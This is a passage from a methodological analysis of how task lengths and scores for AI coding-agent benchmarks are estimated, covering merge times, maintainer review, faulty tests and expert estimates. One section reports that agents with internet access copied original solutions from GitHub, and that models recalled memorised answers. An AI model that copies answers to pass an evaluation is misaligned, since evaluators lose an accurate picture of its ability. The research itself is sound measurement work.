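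The weak link between the size of a change and its merge time suggests that merge time doesn't measure effort. Pansuriya and colleagues point instead to queues for reviewers, slow automated tests, release schedules and differences in how teams work. The weak link doesn't prove it, though, because the size of a change is also a poor guide to effort. Across the projects that Wright and Ziegler studied, the average number of lines changed per commit had a correlation of only 0.21 with estimated coding time.

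Pansuriya and colleagues describe more convincing evidence from a randomised trial at Microsoft. The trial tested Nudge, a tool that reminds authors and reviewers about overdue pull requests. The reminders cut the time to resolution by 60%. A reminder doesn't make the code easier to write or review, so most of the time to resolution must have been spent waiting, at least for overdue requests.

Merge time can overstate or understate how long the work took. Suppose a developer makes a 20-minute repair, opens a pull request at 17:00 on Friday, and sees it merged at 10:00 on Monday. The dates give 65 hours, which is 195 times the actual work time. If another developer works on a feature for a month before opening the request, and a colleague merges it within an hour, the feature appears to have taken much less time than the repair.

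### Records made with AI help

Even a perfect record of active time only shows how long the work took with the tools the developer had. Calculating a time horizon requires the time people take without an AI agent, which newer records often don't provide. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, for traces of coding agents, including instruction files for an agent and commits that list one as a co-author. They estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of the projects had adopted agents as of 21 February 2026, with rapid growth since March 2025. Younger projects were more likely to use them, but large, mature projects had adopted them about as often as small ones.

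These are shares of projects, not of code, and many adopters may use agents for only some of their work. But removing the projects or commits with visible traces of AI use would not leave only human work, because developers can switch the traces off and older AI tools that complete lines of code leave none.

It would also be hard to correct the recorded times for AI help. Robbes and colleagues cite one experiment in which programmers with GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, built a simple web server 55% faster. They cite another in which developers using the AI code editor Cursor in early 2025 became 19% less productive, although they believed they had become faster. No single correction factor would suit both cases, and today's agents are more capable than the tools in either experiment. Robbes and colleagues also found that agent-assisted commits are larger than those people write alone,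 so a threshold or cutoff based on older habits may no longer work.

The Atari project shows how large the error could be. Maier and colleagues say that porting such an emulator would traditionally take many person-months. The commits give 137 hours, less than one working month. An evaluator who used 137 hours as the task length would rate a job of many months as one of a few weeks, and would greatly underestimate the time horizon of an agent that completed it.

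Records from before 2025 avoid most of this problem, but contamination is more likely if the code is public. Old private records would reduce both problems. Companies have plenty of them, but outside evaluators would need permission to use the code as well as the dates.

### METR's internal issues

In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues at METR chose five recent issues, which are descriptions of bugs or requested changes, from one of METR's internal code repositories. They split one issue in two because it described two separate jobs. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to resolve the issues and paid outside baseliners to attempt some of them. They also ran three AI models (GPT-4o, a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1), usually five times per issue.

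Maintainers graded the solutions by hand, as they would review a colleague's pull request. A solution scored 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had small flaws but was still good enough to merge, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, and 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rework.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Baseliner's time | Baseliner's score | GPT-4o's average score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score | o1's average score |
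|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 min | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (slightly different version) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

In issue 1, a data-processing step failed because it couldn't find a file. Issue 8 concerned bootstrapping, a way of calculating error bars by repeatedly resampling the data. Its description was a single sentence saying that the current method did not reweight runs, which is enough for someone who wrote the code but not for a stranger. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten files.

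On the four issues that both groups attempted, the baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. In total, the baseliners took 356 minutes, compared with 35 for the maintainers. The smallest ratio, on issue 8, is probably too low, because the baseliner stopped after 113 minutes with a solution that still needed changes.

Kwa and colleagues found that the models' results were consistent with the baseliners' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR's formula gives a rough check. The three models had time horizons of about 9, 29 and 39 minutes on METR's main tasks. With β = 1, these horizons predict the following average success rates on the four issues that both groups attempted:

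| Model | Actual average score | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from baseliners' times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 56% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 79% | 25% |
| o1 | 43% | 83% | 31% |

The baseliners' times predict better for all three models. An average score includes partial credit, so it isn't quite a success rate, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

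The match does not prove that the baseliners' times are the right measure of difficulty. METR's time horizons are based on how long outsiders took to complete tasks, so outsiders' times on new tasks are easier to compare with them. Horizons based on maintainers' times would have been much shorter and might have predicted the results just as well. Neither set of times explains the differences between individual issues. Issues 1 and 11 and the second part of issue 9 each took a maintainer 5 minutes and a baseliner 69 to 93 minutes. But o1 scored 0.875 on issue 1 and 0.85 on the second part of issue 9, while no model completed issue 11 in about 30 attempts.

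The sample has only four baseliner attempts, one of them on an altered issue and another that fell short of a mergeable solution. All the code came from one organisation, and all the models date from 2024, when time horizons were under an hour. The experiment is good evidence that knowing a project can change the time a task takes by a factor of ten or so, but weak evidence about whose times would best predict what current agents can do.

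### Why neither time is the true one

A maintainer's five minutes and a baseliner's 81 minutes are both correct times, but for people with different knowledge of the code. The maintainer was quick because of months of earlier work, which the five minutes leave out, while the baseliner's time includes learning that would also help with the next ten repairs. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug fixes, has estimates for a third kind of person, an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code.

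Agents differ considerably from all of these people. Kwa and colleagues report that baseliners often lacked knowledge of the tools, and one of them asked what DVC (a program for managing data files) was. The models could already use the tools but were poor at taking account of the wider codebase. Baseliners therefore spent some time on things that take an agent almost no effort, while an agent may fail for lack of something that a maintainer knows without thinking.

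The maintainer's time is usually more useful to a team deciding whether to hand work to an agent. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to review a submission, so an agent saves them very little on a five-minute repair. An outsider's time is more useful for measuring what an agent can do in unfamiliar code. Commit histories and tickets mostly provide the maintainer's time. METR's main tasks use outsiders' times, although METR designed the tasks to need little background knowledge. An evaluator who plots both kinds of task on one curve is therefore combining times that measure different things.

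METR's figures don't support multiplying maintainers' recorded times by ten to estimate baseliners' times on long tasks. On the four issues, the baseliners needed 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes more than the maintainers. The extra time is similar whether the maintainer took 5 minutes or 20, which suggests that learning the project takes a roughly fixed amount of time. With only four issues, this could be a coincidence, and a larger task usually requires someone to understand more of the code. But if much of the extra time is fixed, the ratio between baseliners' and maintainers' times will shrink as tasks get longer.

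Kwa and colleagues note that new junior engineers often take weeks to become useful. If a newcomer spends three weeks (120 hours) learning a project and then does a one-month job (167 hours) as fast as a maintainer would, the total is 287 hours, or 1.7 times the maintainer's time. This ratio is far smaller than the one for the five-minute repairs.

METR could have tested this on the first part of issue 9, which took a maintainer 235 minutes, but it didn't time a baseliner on it. An outsider would need about five and a quarter hours if learning the project adds a fixed 80 minutes, or 47 hours if the typical ratio of 12 from the shorter issues still applies. At the Google wage, one attempt would cost about $750 in the first case and $6,750 in the second. A few such attempts on medium-length tasks would make recorded times much easier to interpret, and would cost less than timing one month-long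 task.

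## Do the tests attached to real work show that the work was done?

A project's history can provide a way to score an agent's work, as well as a time for the task. Developers often add automated tests along with a change, and an evaluator can run the same tests on an agent's attempt at that change. The evaluator then doesn't have to write a scorer or pay people to grade every attempt. But the developers wrote those tests to check one solution. Correct work that takes a different approach can fail them, and work can pass even if a maintainer would send it back.

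### How a past change becomes a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard method in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. For each one, they restored the repository to its state before the change and separated the pull request's tests from its solution. They ran the tests on the old code, then added the solution and ran them again. They kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests collected.

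The agent receives the old code and the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, but not the tests. When it submits its work, a program runs the author's tests along with a median of 51 others that check whether the rest of the project still works, and the agent's code has to pass all of them.

Nobody has to invent the task or write a model solution, and the program can grade any number of agents. Engineers checked every SWE-Lancer test three times, which offset some of the labor saved. Software can also do most of the conversion. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes an automated search that found about 580,000 candidate tasks in 21,000 repositories.

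The evaluator still has to decide what to tell the agent. For *A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a language model write four sets of instructions for the same pull requests, ranging from little more than the title to a description with hints. On one project, the strongest of three Claude models scored 0.30 with the shortest instructions and 0.81 with the fullest. With identical instructions, the three models' scores were never more than 0.17 apart, so the wording affected the score more than the choice of model did. The score measures only whether the agent picked the files that the original developer changed, not whether its code works.

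Requiring tests also excludes some kinds of work. Documentation, design and investigation seldom come with tests that fail before the work and pass after it. Speed improvements often lack them too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that in 17 of 28 cases, the tests merged with coding agents' fixes meant to make software faster also passed on the unfixed code. SWE-bench's filter would discard all 17 cases.

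Most of the tasks that remain are small. The average SWE-bench solution changes 33 lines in one or two files. Developers usually merge a project of several months as many separate pull requests, so a task made from a single pull request loses the continuity that makes long projects worth testing.

### Code that passes but isn't ready to merge

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with manual review on 18 issues from two large open-source repositories, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. Maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original authors' tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

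| Defect | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The original tests could not detect most of the defects in the four passing attempts. A test of whether a function returns the right value does not show whether the agent documented the function or wrote its own tests for it.

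METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing attempts mergeable, about a third of the maintainers' average of 1.3 hours per issue. By that estimate, the agent had saved much of the work. However, the estimates came from people who hadn't written the original changes, and repairs would take a larger fraction of the original time if the four issues were shorter than average. Both projects also have strict standards, so a small, less demanding team might have accepted some of the code.

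Four passing attempts are too few to show how often this happens. In March 2026, METR published a larger study using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had screened for fairness. Four maintainers from three of its projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, covering 95 tasks. They said whether they would merge each one and why. METR counted attempts that failed the tests as rejections.

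METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written the code. This matters because reviewers treat the two differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that survey respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human ones when both had passed the automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower and 21 rated it higher.

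Reviewers also disagree about human work. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written changes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the highest score anyone could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. Suppose that, of a model's attempts, 60% pass the tests and maintainers accept 24%. The corrected acceptance rate is 24%/0.68, or about 35%, so the gap between tests and maintainers shrinks from 36 percentage points to 25.

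The actual average gap was 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 after it. Even with the correction, about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have satisfied a maintainer. Some failed to fix the issue or broke other code, and others worked but fell short on code quality.

The correction is reasonable but imprecise. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. In the example, those limits would give gaps of 16 and 30 points, both substantial. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written code as often as good human code. They may have recognised some of the human changes, since their own projects had already merged them.

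METR's main caveat is that the agents had a single attempt and couldn't revise after feedback, whereas human developers usually go through several rounds of review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally use. On the other hand, METR asked them to ignore missing tests, the most common defect in the passing attempts from 2025. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better.

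METR also converted the results into time horizons, using the rough time estimates that come with SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. There is good evidence that the tests give a longer horizon, but not for the size of the ratio. The tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so the ratio depends heavily on how steep a curve the evaluator fits. With a slope of β = 1, the fall from 60% to 35% in the example would make the time horizon only 2.8 times shorter.

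The study provides weaker evidence about progress over time. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

### Tests that are too strict or too lenient

METR assumed in its study that attempts that fail the tests are bad. The maintainers checked 31 such attempts on 27 issues and found correct work on only one issue. OpenAI found many more wrongly rejected solutions when it examined the problems that a strong model kept failing.

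OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

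In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For one problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour missing from the description. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the agent sees the description of only one.

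The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because the audit sampled problems that a strong model kept failing, and those are more likely to have faulty tests. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the full set, and OpenAI didn't examine the problems outside the sample in this audit. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, likewise conclude that the sample is informative about what goes wrong but not about how often.

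OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has larger changes and human-written requirements, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. After AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of all 731. In a separate review of the same 286 tasks, with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of all 731. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

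OpenAI has an interest in this result, because overly strict tests lower its models' scores. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a separate repair of the benchmark, also found widespread faults and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In nearly half of those 480, the only specific change was to the grading files, such as a script that ran the whole project's tests and could run out of memory.

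Faulty tests can also raise scores. The best models had passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks by the time of OpenAI's audit. If 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of these passes. One task asked for a cache, which stores results for reuse, but the tests checked only what happens when something goes wrong. Dan and colleagues point out that a cache that stored nothing would have passed.

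In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. They produced subtly wrong solutions that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 previously passing solutions from leading agents. The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Some of those rejections may be wrong. Before reporting their main results, Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests depended on details of the original solution. In another study that Wu and colleagues examined, reviewers looked at 77 passing solutions that behaved differently from the original. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide about the other 51. The instructions for many tasks are too vague to settle what counts as correct, and writing more tests can't fix that.

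### Solutions that models already know

Public code also exposes a benchmark to contamination. OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each SWE-bench Verified problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original solution or the exact wording of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI published examples but no rate. The examples show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores.

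Contamination helps a model more when the tests are faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The test for one of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the instructions didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. A capable engineer without that knowledge would probably have failed the test.

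An agent with internet access can look up the solution instead of remembering it. METR excluded several attempts from its 2025 study because the agent had found the original pull request online. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Blocking network access takes little effort and should be standard for every test based on public code.

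### What the remedies cost

Private code offers better protection against contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) uses some repositories bought from startups. Its public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which make it legally risky for companies to train commercial models on the code. The licences helped, but OpenAI still found some contamination, though no model reproduced a complete solution. Experts can also write new tasks and keep most of them private, as with 76 of the 100 tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), but writing new tasks gives up much of the saving.

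The evaluator pays for a private repository once, and converting its history costs no more than converting a public one's, so most of the saving remains. But outsiders can't inspect private tests, which are no less likely to be faulty. OpenAI and Scale AI found the problems in SWE-bench Pro by examining its public tasks.

Cutoff dates are an even cheaper way to limit contamination. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a benchmark limited to issues created after January 2024. The system in *SWE-rebench* (2025) adds new tasks continuously and marks a result as possibly contaminated if the issue is older than the model. Both collect tasks automatically, so they keep nearly all of the savings. But a cutoff stops working once developers train models on more recent code, and the January 2024 cutoff no longer protects against contamination in current models. Replacing old tasks also makes scores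 harder to compare, because the new tasks may be easier or harder.

Cutoff dates work poorly for long projects. A project that took six months has to start and finish after the model's training data ends, and by then a newer model may be available. Recent projects are also more likely to involve coding agents, which makes their recorded times less reliable.

Neither remedy fixes faulty tests, and fixing them takes people's time. Dan and colleagues paid 23 engineers for 404 hours to check the 200 tasks that their audits had flagged. At the Google wage, that comes to about $58,000, or $90 for each of the 642 tasks they kept. The total is less than half of the $144,000 that timing one month-long task might cost, so this expense also leaves most of the saving intact.

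When the team rewrote an instruction during the repair, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original solution did the task from the new text and had to pass the hidden tests. Recording how long these engineers took would have given the benchmark a human baseline with almost no extra work. However, the repaired tasks are now too easy for the best agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completes 99.4% of them, which leaves too few failures to fit a time horizon.

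Maintainers can judge aspects of quality that tests miss, but the evaluator has to pay them again to review each new agent's work. This is affordable for small changes because the reviews are short. In METR's experiment on its own code, a review took 3.5 minutes on average, so reviewing one attempt at each of the 95 tasks in the March 2026 study would take about five and a half hours.

Month-long work would take much longer to review. Suppose a maintainer needs a full day for each attempt, at a cost of about $1,150 at the Google wage. Reviewing eight attempts by one agent would then cost about $9,200, and after 16 agents the reviews would cost more than timing people on the task. Letting agents revise their work, as human developers do, would add another review for each round. A purpose-built long task may also need expert graders, so using one might not avoid all of this expense. An evaluator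 could reduce the expense by running the tests on every attempt and paying maintainers to review only a random sample, including some attempts that failed the tests.

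## How accurate are expert estimates when nobody is timed?

The cheapest way to estimate a task's length is to ask a specialist how long it would take. The specialist can answer in minutes even if the work would take a month, and the task doesn't need a price or a commit history. METR already relies on such estimates for most of its tasks of eight hours or more. On tasks short enough to check, one estimate is only somewhat less reliable than one timed attempt. Errors that change with task length are a more serious problem, because they can make agents appear to improve much faster or slower than they do.

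### How evaluators collect estimates

METR's researchers estimate a single completion time for any task that nobody has completed under timed conditions, sometimes after consulting an expert. According to Kwa and colleagues, the researchers compare the task with similar ones that have successful baselines. They also look at quality-assurance runs, in which someone works through the task to check that it functions. These runs give actual working times, but not under strict baseline conditions.

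The hours can also come from someone with a reason to exaggerate. The contributor who wrote the *Notes* had to recruit a playtester, and both earned more if the playtester reported more hours. Nobody completed a baseline of the task, so those reported hours were METR's main evidence of its length. The contributor trusts the playtester but is uneasy about the incentive. METR's data list the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, so at least one figure is probably wrong. Asking someone which version was longer would have exposed the problem without timing anyone.

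For GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI asked experts in each occupation to estimate how long its tasks would take, then averaged their estimates (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Each task received five human reviews on average. The estimates average seven hours per task, and the longest are several weeks. Averaging reduces reviewers' random errors but not an error they all share. OpenAI then multiplied each task's estimated time by the occupation's median hourly wage to give the task a dollar value, which is the reverse of the SWE-Lancer conversion. GDPval's dollar values can't serve as a check on its hours because they are calculated from those hours.

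*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded working times for the 220 public GDPval tasks. The times cover setting up, reading the source files, doing the work and checking it. If the experts recorded them independently of the reviewers' estimates, comparing the two would be a good test of estimates for office work. In the same paper, experts who used AI took about 23% less time on average. Evaluators therefore need to tell estimators whether to assume AI help, since many professionals now use it by habit.

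An evaluator can also ask experts for a range, such as 4 to 16 hours, and use its geometric mean of 8 hours as the task length. Experts can answer faster if they choose from a few fixed ranges, or buckets, but the evaluator then treats every task in a bucket as equally long.

When a benchmark has no estimates at all, evaluators may have to make their own. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, compared time horizons across nine benchmarks, most of which METR hadn't built. The task lengths came from very different kinds of evidence:

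| Benchmark | Type of task | Source of the task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Average of two experts' time annotations |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | Rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes for easy, medium or hard |
| Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | Division of a 180-minute exam among its 15 questions |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | One METR researcher's own times on a sample |
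| OSWorld | Operating a computer | Length of human demonstrations |

METR warns that the trends in this comparison are fairly sensitive to the assumed task lengths.

### SWE-bench Verified's four buckets

Expert estimates can go wrong by leaving out the time it takes to learn a codebase, as they did in SWE-bench Verified. Contractors sorted its 500 tasks into four buckets by estimated completion time: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. They had to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase, whereas METR's human baseliners do that learning while being timed.

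Kwa and colleagues assigned each bucket a single task length, the geometric mean of its limits. The first bucket's length is 3.9 minutes, or √(1 × 15), which implies a lower limit of one minute. The last bucket's length is eight hours, with an upper limit of 16 hours, but it holds only three tasks.

They then checked the lengths with seven baselines on six tasks:

| Bucket | Assigned length | Tasks timed | Average baseline time |
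|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 min | 4 | 32.9 min |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 min | 0 | none |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 min | 2 | 131.6 min |
| More than 4 hours | 480 min | 0 | none |

The four tasks in the first bucket took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is 8.4 times the bucket's assigned length, while the average in the third bucket is only 10% above its assigned length.

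Seven baselines are too few to show how large the error is. If baseline times are roughly log-normal, the usual 95% interval around the 32.9 minutes runs from 6 minutes to three hours. Even the lower end is above 3.9 minutes, so the assigned length is very probably too short for outsiders. Part of the gap comes from METR's conversion of the contractors' estimates, because the contractors said only that each task would take less than 15 minutes. The 84-minute task took 5.6 times that limit, but 21 times the assigned length.

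The contractors may have been right about the engineer they had in mind. If every baseliner needed 29 minutes to learn enough about the project, whatever the task, a 3.9-minute repair would take 32.9 minutes and a two-hour task would take 149, which is close to the measured 131.6. METR's internal issues showed a similar pattern, with outsiders needing roughly an extra hour or more per issue. The buckets can therefore be about right for someone who knows the code but badly wrong for comparison with METR's other tasks.

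### How an error can change the growth rate

A wrong hourly wage leaves the growth rate alone because it changes every task length by the same factor. An error that varies with length does change the growth rate. Suppose the assigned length depends on the true length t as follows:

assigned length = c · t^k

Here c is a constant factor and k describes how the error changes with task length. If k = 1, every estimate is off by the same factor. If k = 2, the estimate quadruples when the true task length doubles, so one doubling of the time horizon looks like two. The measured doubling time is the true doubling time divided by k.

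Errors in the growth rate affect long-range forecasts much more than errors in the current time horizon. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 218 days, agents would reach a month-long horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the estimate of o1's horizon would add 0.6 years to that forecast, while doubling the estimate of the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

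For models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 143 days on METR's own tasks. They suggest the bucket errors as a possible reason. Short tasks with lengths that are too low make the weaker models' horizons too short, so later models seem to have come further:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
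| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 18.2 min | 5.9 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (later version) | 29.0 min | 16.9 min |
| o1 | 39.2 min | 51.2 min |

The seven baselines give a rough idea of whether the error is large enough. The first and third buckets were assigned lengths of 3.9 and 120 minutes, which are 4.9 doublings apart. The baseliners' times were 32.9 and 131.6 minutes, which are only two doublings apart. This makes k about 2.5 and turns the 70-day doubling time into 173 days, longer than the 143 days on METR's tasks. The error could therefore explain the whole difference, if the baselines are representative.

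There are probably other causes too. The two shortest horizons are below 3.9 minutes, the length of the benchmark's shortest task, so they are extrapolated from the fitted curve. The results also came from SWE-bench's public repository, and differences between the teams' agent software could have affected the trend.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon fell roughly sixfold when maintainers did the grading. METR calculated that fall from SWE-bench Verified's time estimates, so the same error affects it. If k = 2.5, the fall would be only about twofold in outsiders' working time.

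METR's main suite is less vulnerable to this kind of error because its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. On SWE-bench Verified, the ratio of baseline time to assigned length fell from 8.4 to 1.1, or about three doublings. That is most of the 4.9 doublings between the two buckets, but less than a quarter of the 13.3 between METR's shortest and longest tasks. An error of that size spread across METR's whole suite would change the doubling time by a factor of about 1.3, compared with 2.5 on SWE-bench Verified. The effect would be larger for a trend that covers only recent models, because their horizons span a much narrower range.

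Mock AIME, in the July 2025 comparison, shows how much the assumed range of question times can affect the estimated doubling time. Without timing people on the questions, METR assumed that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. It then adjusted the times for success rates, which it estimated at 98% for the first question and 10% for the last. A question that one person in ten can solve counts as ten times as long, so if the last question is also the longest, the range grows from a factor of 5 to a factor of 49. METR found a doubling time of about three months. With a range of only 5, the same progress through the questions would give a doubling time of about seven months.

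### How far off METR's estimates are

For some tasks, METR also has both an estimate and a later successful baseline. In its March analysis of modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that 80% of these estimates were within a factor of four of the measured length. By comparison, 80% of single baselines were within a factor of about three of the task's true length, which METR approximated by averaging several baselines.

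METR describes these errors as log-normal, with standard deviations of 1.05 for estimates and 0.78 for single timed baselines on a natural log scale. The information in a measurement is inversely proportional to the square of its standard deviation. An estimate without consistent bias therefore provides about 55% (0.78²/1.05²) as much information as one timed baseline, and for a month-long task it costs far less.

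Expert estimates may not replace timing as well for long tasks, however. METR could compare estimates with measured times only for tasks that someone had completed while being timed. Estimates are needed for the tasks that nobody attempted or finished, and those may be harder to judge.

Even errors with no consistent direction can make the longest tasks look too long. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks that truly take 8 hours and 4 that take 32, and every estimate is either half or double the true length, with equal probability. On average, 12 tasks will be estimated at 16 hours. Ten of them really take 8 hours and two take 32, so the geometric mean of their true lengths is only about 10 hours. The 16-hour estimates are too high overall because the suite has more 8-hour tasks than 32-hour ones, so more of these estimates come from doubling than from halving.

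METR thinks this is probably happening with the longest tasks in its suite, inflating the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, it added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extended the trend back to zero error. This lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers the correction very uncertain and can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. A simpler test, which capped task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

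The correction made little difference to the 50% horizon for models before Claude Opus 4.5, so random errors may have exaggerated recent growth as well as the latest horizons. But a 36% reduction is only 0.64 of a doubling, or about 12 weeks of progress at the 131-day doubling time that METR (2026) found for models since 2023.

Consistent errors could further exaggerate how quickly agents improve by stretching the range of task lengths. The *Notes* contributor points out that timed tasks tend to be easier, and counting only successful attempts makes them look shorter. Estimated tasks tend to be harder, and incentives like the playtester's could make them look longer.

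### What research on software projects suggests

Software companies have compared estimates with actual working time for decades. *A review of software surveys on software effort estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) found that 60–80% of projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule, with average overruns of 30–40%. These errors are much smaller than METR's factor of four, but they make the companies' estimates look more accurate than they were. Positive and negative errors partly cancel in an average, and a team that is running late can drop features to stay near its estimate, whereas someone estimating a benchmark task has no influence over the work.

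Experts also give inconsistent estimates when they estimate the same task twice. In *Inconsistency of expert judgment-based estimates of software development effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) had seven experienced professionals estimate 60 tasks over three months, with six of the tasks appearing twice. One person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average. Asking several people, as OpenAI did for GDPval, should remove much of this inconsistency.

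Whether large tasks have larger errors is harder to establish. *How does project size affect cost estimation error?* (Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham, 2012) showed that the answer depends on how researchers define size. Studies that group projects by actual cost find that overruns increase with size, while studies that group them by estimated cost find a decrease or no change. Much of this is a statistical artefact, because going badly over budget raises a project's actual cost and so places it among the large projects. Controlled experiments avoid the problem by varying the size of the work, and usually find that people underestimate more as size increases.

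That is the opposite of the pattern in METR's SWE-bench check, where the short tasks had the largest underestimates. Learning time probably explains the difference, since the SWE-bench estimates left it out and the baseliners' times included it. For month-long tasks, learning time should matter less, and the tendency to underestimate large jobs may matter more. That tendency would make measured horizons too short and their growth too slow. But overestimated tasks tend to end up among the longest in a suite, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody has timed enough long tasks to show which effect is larger.

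### Timing a random sample to correct the rest

An evaluator can reduce these errors by timing people on only some of the tasks. The evaluator first collects an estimate for every task, using the same instructions about what the worker knows and whether AI help is allowed. The evaluator then times people on a random sample of tasks from each range of estimated lengths and uses the results to correct the other estimates.

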